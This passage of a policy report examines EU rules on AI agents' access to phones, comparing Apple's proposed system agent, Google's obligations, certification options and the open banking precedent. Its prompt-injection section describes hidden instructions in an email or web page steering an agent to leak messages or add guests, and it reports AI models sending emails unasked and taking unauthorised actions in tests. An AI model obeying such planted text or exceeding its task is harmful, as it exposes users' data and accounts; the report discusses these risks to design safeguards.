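The meeting is an easy case because ChatGPT doesn't need to know much. Suppose the user instead asks for a time next week that suits everyone, and for a tactful explanation to the architect, who has already had to reschedule twice. Doing this well requires reading the calendar and the old emails. If only the system agent may read them, Apple's AI handles most of the task and ChatGPT only relays messages. If ChatGPT receives the emails, the user loses much of the privacy that the system agent was supposed to provide.

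Apple says developers could still compete on the quality of their AI. But much of a personal assistant's quality depends on how it uses personal information, so developers could compete this way only if the system agent gave them enough of that information. For example, the agent could ask the user to approve sharing the architect's last three emails for this one task. That would reveal more than Apple seems to want, but far less than continuous access to the screen would.

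The system agent would also have access to what people ask rival assistants to do. The software could run entirely on the phone, so Apple's staff and servers wouldn't necessarily see those requests. But even a count of the most common ones would help Apple decide which features to add to Siri. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says that designated platforms may not use data generated by other businesses to compete against them. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether Apple obeyed that rule inside its operating system.

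A rival would also be limited to the actions that Apple had chosen to support. If OpenAI thought of a new kind of task, it might have to wait for Apple to add it. Apple's reading of the law would make this worse, because Apple argues that Article 6(7) covers only features and uses that the platform owner's own services already have. OpenAI could then match Siri on the iPhone but would have no right to the additional access it needed to do more than Siri.

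The simplest protection against favouritism would be to send Siri's requests through the same system agent, with the same limits and delays. Apple does not offer this in its submission. It also rejects equal treatment in vetting as a "false equivalence", arguing that the platform owner is responsible for the whole system. Apple doesn't need to check its own identity, but a malicious email could mislead Siri as well as ChatGPT, so Siri needs limits on its actions too.

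### Whether the system agent could be misled

Apple writes that every large language model is vulnerable to prompt injection. It cites a public competition, reported in March 2026, in which attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models tested. But Apple describes its own system agent as "AI-native", so that agent would presumably be vulnerable too.

In the meeting example, the architect's invitation might contain a hidden instruction to copy every message to an outside address. The system agent would keep the invitation away from ChatGPT, but it would have to read the invitation itself, and it can send messages.

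An attacker could also reach the system agent through ChatGPT. If a malicious web page caused ChatGPT to add a stranger to the guest list, the resulting request would look normal to the system agent. Apple says the system must keep actions within "actual expressed user intent", but the system agent would have only ChatGPT's report of that intent. To check the report, it would need access to the user's conversation with ChatGPT, which would give Apple's software even more information about a competitor's service.

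A safer design would use the AI model to interpret requests and ordinary software to approve them. Fixed rules could stop the agent from messaging anyone who wasn't already a guest, and a confirmation screen could take the names directly from the address book. Apple has not explained how it would divide the work between the two. A shared agent would let Apple fix a weakness for every assistant at once, but the weakness would affect every assistant's users until it did.

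### Why European iPhones don't have Siri AI

Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and said the same day that the feature would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with iOS 27. Apple Watches there would not get it either, because they need a paired iPhone that has it. App developers in the EU cannot test or use the new Siri features on these devices. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, because the DMA's gatekeeper rules do not cover their operating systems (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*).

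Apple blames the Commission, which it says rejected all its proposals, including an offer to launch Siri AI and introduce the Trusted System Agent gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, regulators wanted it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to the phone without the user's continuing oversight.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". He claimed that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The Commission also said that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards (MacRumors, *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access*).

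Apple's and the Commission's accounts differ less than they seem to. Under Apple's plan, Siri AI would have had a head start of up to 18 months on at least some functions. Apple considers this a gradual rollout, while the Commission considers it an exemption. As the Commission says, the DMA does not forbid Apple from launching Siri AI. But Apple could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover if it launched without giving rivals the required access, so the law clearly affected its decision.

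Apple's account leaves out how little it gave regulators to approve. According to Politis, Apple first proposed the system agent in November 2025 and wanted approval before starting to build it. MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026) reports that a Commission official told the Financial Times that Apple had supplied no concrete proposal beyond the general idea. Apple had good reason not to build expensive software that regulators might reject, but for much less money it could have written a detailed specification with examples of what a rival would receive for each request.

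The same official said that Apple's delay could entrench Siri AI for at least two years before others had a chance to compete. Apple can reasonably ask why Google, which already had Gemini on Android phones in Europe, got until August 2027 to open most of the features to rivals. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* describes Google as asking forgiveness and Apple as asking permission. But Google now has binding deadlines for a published list of features, while Apple wanted approval for a plan with few details. The Commission could offer Apple a similar timetable once it knew what Apple intended to build.

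Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* doubts Apple's security explanation because Apple is launching Siri AI on the Mac, where outside software faces fewer restrictions. In November 2026, MacRumors reported that Google's Gemini could now operate Mac apps in an isolated window while the user did something else. Phones may need stricter limits, since people carry them everywhere and use them to receive banking codes. But if Apple allows Google's agent on the Mac, it needs to explain why the same kind of isolated window would be unacceptable on an iPhone.

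Google also supplies Apple with the Gemini models that power Siri AI, and Scott Morton calls for a separate investigation of the partnership. If Apple used the same models for the system agent, OpenAI's requests on the iPhone would depend on two competitors, Google for the models and Apple for the operating system.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed Siri AI with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, on 30 June. A Commission spokesperson called the exchange "constructive". On 18 August, Lefebvre reported that Apple still had no clear timetable for bringing Siri AI to European iPhones and iPads. Apple released iOS 27 in September and added more Siri AI languages on 26 October, but neither side appears to have announced an agreement.

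## The options for control compared

Control over phone agents consists of several powers, and one company does not have to hold them all. These include setting the conditions an agent must meet, testing the agent against them, granting access, suspending it in an emergency, and hearing developers' appeals. App developers may also be able to refuse an agent inside their own apps, and users consent on their own devices.

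### Who holds each power

| Power | Accessibility service, for Google Play apps | Gemini's screen automation | Second Doubao phone | EU order, from 2027 | Apple's proposed system agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the conditions | Google | Google | ByteDance | Google, after consultation | Apple |
| Testing agents | Google | Google and device maker | ByteDance and ZTE | Google or an approved certifier | Apple |
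| Granting access | User, once Google has approved the app | Google and device maker | ZTE | Google or an approved certifier | Apple, request by request |
| Suspending access | Google | Google and device maker | ByteDance and ZTE | Google | Apple |
| Hearing appeals | Google | Not specified | Not specified | A body that Google appoints | Not specified |
| Refusing an agent in one app | Developer, partly, by hiding sensitive controls | No clear way | Developer | Developer for structured actions, no clear way for screen automation | Developer, by choosing which actions to offer |
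| Consenting on one device | User | User | User | User, who can also bypass certification | User, when Apple asks |

The entries for testing and suspension on the Doubao phone, and most of those for Apple's system agent, are inferences from how each system works.

In all five cases, the company that writes the conditions also has its own agent. The EU order lets outsiders test agents and grant access, but Google still approves those outsiders. Wolters Kluwer calls this "enforced self-regulation", meaning Google regulates access itself and the Commission checks afterwards. A regulator can easily check whether an app holds a particular permission, but deciding whether an agent is "adequately hardened" takes judgement, so those reviews will be slower and less consistent.

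Whoever suspends an agent needs speed and fresh information about attacks, and Google has both. The conditions can go through months of public comment without harming anyone. An appeal is worth little if the judge has a stake in the result. These differences are a good reason to leave emergency suspension with Google and have someone else write the conditions and hear appeals.

Kleidermacher and Liderman, the Google security managers, argue against such a split, saying that a qualification process without strong enforcement by the platform is "mere security theater". They are right that Android has to do the enforcing, but it can enforce someone else's decision. For example, an independent body could decide which assistants' signing certificates Android accepts.

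### Seven possible decision-makers

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases. Each row describes an arrangement in which one party has the main say over which agents get access.

| Who decides | Deceptive apps | Hijacked honest agents | Fair competition | Disabled users | Privacy | Speed of response | Accountability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform owner | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
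| App store | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Device maker | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| App developer | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
| User consent alone | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Independent certifiers under a regulator | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Direct public licensing | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |

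A **platform owner** can keep deceptive apps out, act quickly, and build limits that hold even when an attacker controls the agent. But it can also protect its own assistant from competition without refusing anyone access outright. Wolters Kluwer points out that a rival assistant needs equal treatment when the user opens it, when it gathers context, when it acts, and when it needs computing power. Worse access at any one of these stages could make it uncompetitive. Fewer companies see the user's data under this option, but Bologa notes that a rival might collect less of it or process it on the phone. People who distrust Google's data practices cannot benefit from such a rival if it lacks the access it needs to be useful.

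An **app store** can review only the apps that developers submit. Android Authority reports that Google's Play Protect scanner found 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025. The figure doesn't show how many of them reached a victim or used the accessibility service, but it gives an idea of how many apps a store never reviews. A store also doesn't review the AI model on the developer's servers, which is where most of the weakness to hijacking lies. If Google runs the store, the competition problem remains.

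Google emphasises the **device maker**. Its *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants already have safe access because phone makers play "a key role in vetting them". One advantage is that an assistant rejected by Samsung may find another manufacturer, as Doubao found ZTE. But users then have to buy that manufacturer's phone, which is a heavy burden for a disabled person who depends on one assistant and has already set up a phone that suits them. Safety standards and the speed of repairs would also vary between manufacturers, and EPICENTER counts hundreds of them, with more than 24,000 Android device models.

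**App developers** know best which actions in their own apps are dangerous, and they can block those actions quickly. But they cannot control what an agent does in other apps. They can also use a general right to refuse agents against a competitor, as the Doubao dispute showed. A refusal may shut out customers who cannot operate the app by hand.

**User consent alone** gives every developer an equal chance and lets disabled people choose tools that no reviewer would have thought of. It fails when users are deceived, as the banking trojans show. Consent can also go wrong with an honest agent. Bologa cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from their account after they had told it only to "continue". Giving users the power to refuse access is safer, because they don't have to judge whether an agent is safe in order to refuse. The Free Software Foundation Europe asked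 in FSFE's *DMA* (2026) that users be able to remove AI components completely, and that companies not reinstall or reactivate them without explicit consent.

**Independent certifiers under a regulator** are the best option overall, provided that the regulator, not Google, approves them and appoints the appeals body. This would change the EU order significantly and remove the conflict of interest that makes platform owners poor judges of their rivals. Scott Morton, writing about the Commission's April draft, expected equal access to make AI companies in Europe more attractive to founders and investors, because success would depend on the quality of the service.

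Certifiers have their own conflict of interest, since applicants may look for the most lenient one. The regulator could reduce this by publishing common tests and repeating some of them itself. A certificate can also outlast the conditions that justified it. EPICENTER notes that in 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a legitimate security company with very deep access to customers' computers, caused failures worldwide. That is another reason for retesting and quick suspension.

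Under **direct public licensing**, a government body would do the testing and grant the access. It would have no product to protect and would answer to the courts. Some of the expertise exists. Bologa reports that the Commission's AI Office has sent information requests under the EU's AI Act to more than 30 AI companies, some of them about safety and security. But testing every new version of every phone agent is a much bigger job than sending those requests. A slow licensing office would hurt small developers most, and a government could use licences to favour domestic companies.

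ITIF (2026) criticized parts of the Commission's April draft as "de facto public utility regulation". The phrase fits public licensing better than it fits the final order, which leaves most decisions with Google. But utility-style rules are a fairly ordinary response when one company controls something its competitors cannot do without. The better objection to public licensing is that agents change too fast for a licensing office to keep up.

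US authorities have acted on how Google distributes Gemini. The government brought an antitrust case, *United States v. Google*, in 2020 over payments that made Google the default search engine on phones and other devices, and the judge ruled in 2024 that Google had broken the law. Electe's *Google Can't Bundle Gemini Anymore. Now What?* discusses the remedies that followed. A rule against bundling affects which assistant comes with a phone, but it does not give a downloaded assistant permission to read and press the controls of other apps, which the EU order requires.

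No option rates well on accountability, because choosing who admits an agent does not settle who pays for the damage it causes. Google's help page leaves much of that risk with Gemini's users. The EU's pending reform of payments law offers a better model. It would move the cost of some scams, such as those in which a criminal impersonates bank staff, from customers to payment providers. Online platforms that know about fraudulent content and fail to remove it would then have to reimburse the providers that refunded the victims, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*. A similar rule could make a platform owner or certifier pay if it ignored a credible report that attackers were hijacking an agent.

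### A numerical example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 developers apply for access to screen automation, and 20 of them are criminals. The reviewers catch 90% of the criminals and wrongly reject 5% of the honest developers.

They stop 18 criminals and let 2 through. Of the 980 honest developers, they approve 931 and reject 49. About 1 in 470 approved agents is malicious, compared with 1 in 50 applicants, so the review is very useful to users. It looks worse to the developers it turns away, because nearly three-quarters of them (49 of 67) are honest.

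Suppose also that each criminal reaches 10,000 people, and that 5% of them turn on the access for an approved agent. The two approved criminals then have 2 × 10,000 × 5% = 1,000 victims. With no review, all 20 would have 10,000 victims in total.

A user bypass gives the 18 rejected criminals another way to get access. They have to coach each person past extra warnings, so fewer people will complete the bypass. If 1% of each criminal's 10,000 targets do, the bypass adds 18 × 10,000 × 1% = 1,800 victims.

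| Share of targets who complete the bypass | Victims of the 2 approved criminals | Victims of the 18 rejected criminals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 180 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,800 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

If 5% of targets complete the bypass, it cancels the whole benefit of the review. It does more harm than the reviewers' mistakes once about 0.56% of targets, or roughly 1 in 180, complete it.

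Better reviewers would not help much. If 1% of people complete the bypass, perfect reviewers would reject all 20 criminals, but those criminals would still find 2,000 victims through the bypass, 800 fewer than before. Halving the share of people who complete the bypass would help slightly more, reducing the number of victims to 1,900.

The example also counts only criminals who apply, and a criminal who can use the bypass has no reason to apply. If another 100 criminals skipped the review and persuaded 1% of their targets to use the bypass, they would add 10,000 victims, as many as if there were no review. The estimated harm therefore depends mainly on how many criminals use the bypass and what share of people they can persuade to use it. Some of these victims would have lost their money anyway to a trojan using the accessibility service, so the true increase would be smaller.

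Google could estimate the share before launch by having researchers try to coach volunteers through a prototype. Bologa wants independent experts to test whether the order's safeguards can withstand this kind of abuse, and the coaching trial would be a good first test.

The bypass does little for the 49 honest developers. If each would have had 500 users with a certificate and gets 100 through the bypass, each still loses 80% of its users. If an appeals body instead approves 40 of them and, by mistake, one of the criminals, about 16,000 more people get an agent they wanted, but there are 400 more victims. Whether the appeals body is worth having depends on how much each victim loses.

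Quick suspension would reduce the harm from the approved criminals. If each takes 10 victims a day for 50 days, stopping them after five days would cut the total from 1,000 victims to 100. Hijacking could matter more than any of this. If an honest, approved agent had a million users and attackers hijacked it for one in a thousand of them, there would be another 1,000 victims.

### The open banking precedent

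European banks had a similar problem before phone agents existed. To show customers their spending, budgeting apps would ask for their online banking passwords, log in as them and read the pages, a practice called screen scraping. These logins could look to the bank much like a thief using a stolen password.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, took effect in January 2018 and gave authorised firms the right to access a customer's payment account if the customer agreed. Some firms collect account information and others start payments. The European Court of Auditors (2025) explains that a bank could either build a dedicated interface, through which a firm's software requests data directly, or let the firm use the same web pages as customers. A firm using the customer pages had to identify itself so the bank could distinguish it from the customer or a thief.

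Technical standards set out how this would work, and the rules on access to account data applied from September 2019. Banks with a dedicated interface generally had to let firms fall back on the customer pages if the interface failed. The standards also covered strong customer authentication, which requires two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint).

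Most European firms of this kind now connect through the dedicated interfaces and lack the technology to scrape screens, according to The Paypers. A new Payment Services Regulation would drop the fallback requirement and allow scraping only when the interface is completely unavailable. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors approved the reform on 22 April 2026. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* (2026) gave 2026 as the expected year of formal adoption.

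The evidence on competition is mixed. Polasik, Butor-Keler and colleagues, drawing on studies by experts from 30 countries, judged PSD2 an effective way to build open technical infrastructure and make the payments market more competitive. The auditors were more critical. Banks had to provide the data for free, so they had little reason to provide it well. Building the interfaces cost the industry about €2.2 billion, plus around €0.3 billion a year, although the Commission had assumed minimal costs.

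The directive also set no common standard for the interfaces, so their quality varied. Firms complained that some banks made customers prove their identity several times or type in account numbers. Fewer than 5% of EU consumers used open banking by 2021, compared with 7% in the United Kingdom in December 2021 and 11% in October 2023. The British system had a dedicated body that wrote a common standard, at first for the nine largest banks, and published monthly performance figures. These arrangements may explain some of the difference, but the auditors warn that nobody has reliable data on the number of users.

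There is less evidence on security. The briefing *Payment services framework* (2025) reports that the Commission's review of PSD2 found consumers still at risk of fraud, but this finding covers payments in general, not whether bank interfaces are safer than screen scraping. They should be safer, because customers need not share a password and the bank can limit what each firm receives, but it is unclear by how much.

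Phone regulators could copy several of the later changes to the payments rules. The payments reform requires a bank's dedicated interface to respond as quickly as its online banking does. A similar rule would suit Google's screen automation well. European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says the reform lists obstacles that banks may not put in the way of authorised firms. A similar list for Android could ban repeated identity checks that Gemini's users don't face. Monthly figures on speed and failures would let rivals show that their access was worse.

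The comparison with open banking is limited, mainly because a bank opens its own service, whose accounts and payments it understands, while Google would be opening a way into other companies' apps. A closer equivalent to PSD2 would be a law requiring supermarkets and messaging services to offer structured app actions. The EU order does not require this, and such a law might be too expensive for a small shop, which has far less money than a bank to build and maintain an interface.

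Public authorities also license the open banking firms, whereas Google would run the certification of phone agents. Even with public licensing, national supervisors had inconsistent powers and obligations, according to the briefing on the PSD2 review. And a budgeting app that requests last month's transactions does roughly the same thing every time, while an AI agent with a valid licence may do something quite different after it reads a malicious message.

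### Narrower access

A mistake does less damage if each agent gets less access, whoever makes the decisions. Kleidermacher and Liderman quote Ashwini Rao of the security company Eydle, who suggests judging risk by the level of access, the scope of the data and the type of action. An agent ordering groceries needs a shopping list, one supermarket app and the ability to fill a basket, but not the user's messages or the power to pay.

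Under a narrow system, Android would limit the agent to those two apps for that one task and leave the payment to the user. If a malicious review hijacked the agent, the attacker could see the shopping list and perhaps the home address, and could add the wrong things to the basket. The attacker could not reach the user's email or bank.

In the numerical example, if leaving payments to the user prevented nine thefts in ten, the number of victims would fall from 2,800 to 280, well below the 1,000 under a review with no bypass and no payment limit. This would work only if the limits also applied to agents that bypass certification. The EU order requires a way around certification, but the bypass should not also let an agent press "Pay" or use every app freely. Google could offer an uncertified assistant the same narrow access as a certified one, and the user's mistake would then do much less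 harm.

Narrow access also helps when nobody is attacking. Bologa describes a cyber evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI models on the live internet. The testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary phone assistants. But it is still a reason to limit what an agent can do if it strays from its task.

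Developers will ask for more than they need. EPICENTER cites a review that found companies using the EU's access rules had requested notification content, Wi-Fi history and full message histories. Permission that ends with the task would make such requests easier to refuse, because the developer would have to explain why this task needed that data. It would also help with EPICENTER's complaint that the rules have no way to revise access as assistants become more autonomous, because access would come up for review with each new task.

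Logs would let users notice access they had forgotten and withdraw it. The payments reform will give bank customers a dashboard of the firms that can see their data. The unfinished Android page for agents that Mehta and AssembleDebug described could serve the same purpose. For a supermarket order, a useful log entry would show which apps the agent opened, what it changed and where the instruction came from.

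These limits have drawbacks. Someone comparing prices in five shopping apps would have to approve each one, unless Android asked once for the whole task. A confirmation that requires a fingerprint or a precise tap would exclude some disabled users, so the system would need to accept other methods, such as a physical switch. The limits must also apply to Gemini. Otherwise, Google could cite security to justify making every rival assistant more tiresome to use than its own.

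Some assistants cannot work within narrow limits. For example, one that offers a flight number when a friend asks about it has to follow the conversation before the user has given it any task. The choice of who controls access matters most when access is continuous, yet the EU order leaves continuous sensor data outside certification. A regulator that wanted to address the highest stakes first would start with continuous access, and could leave access for a single grocery order to the user and a few firm limits in Android.
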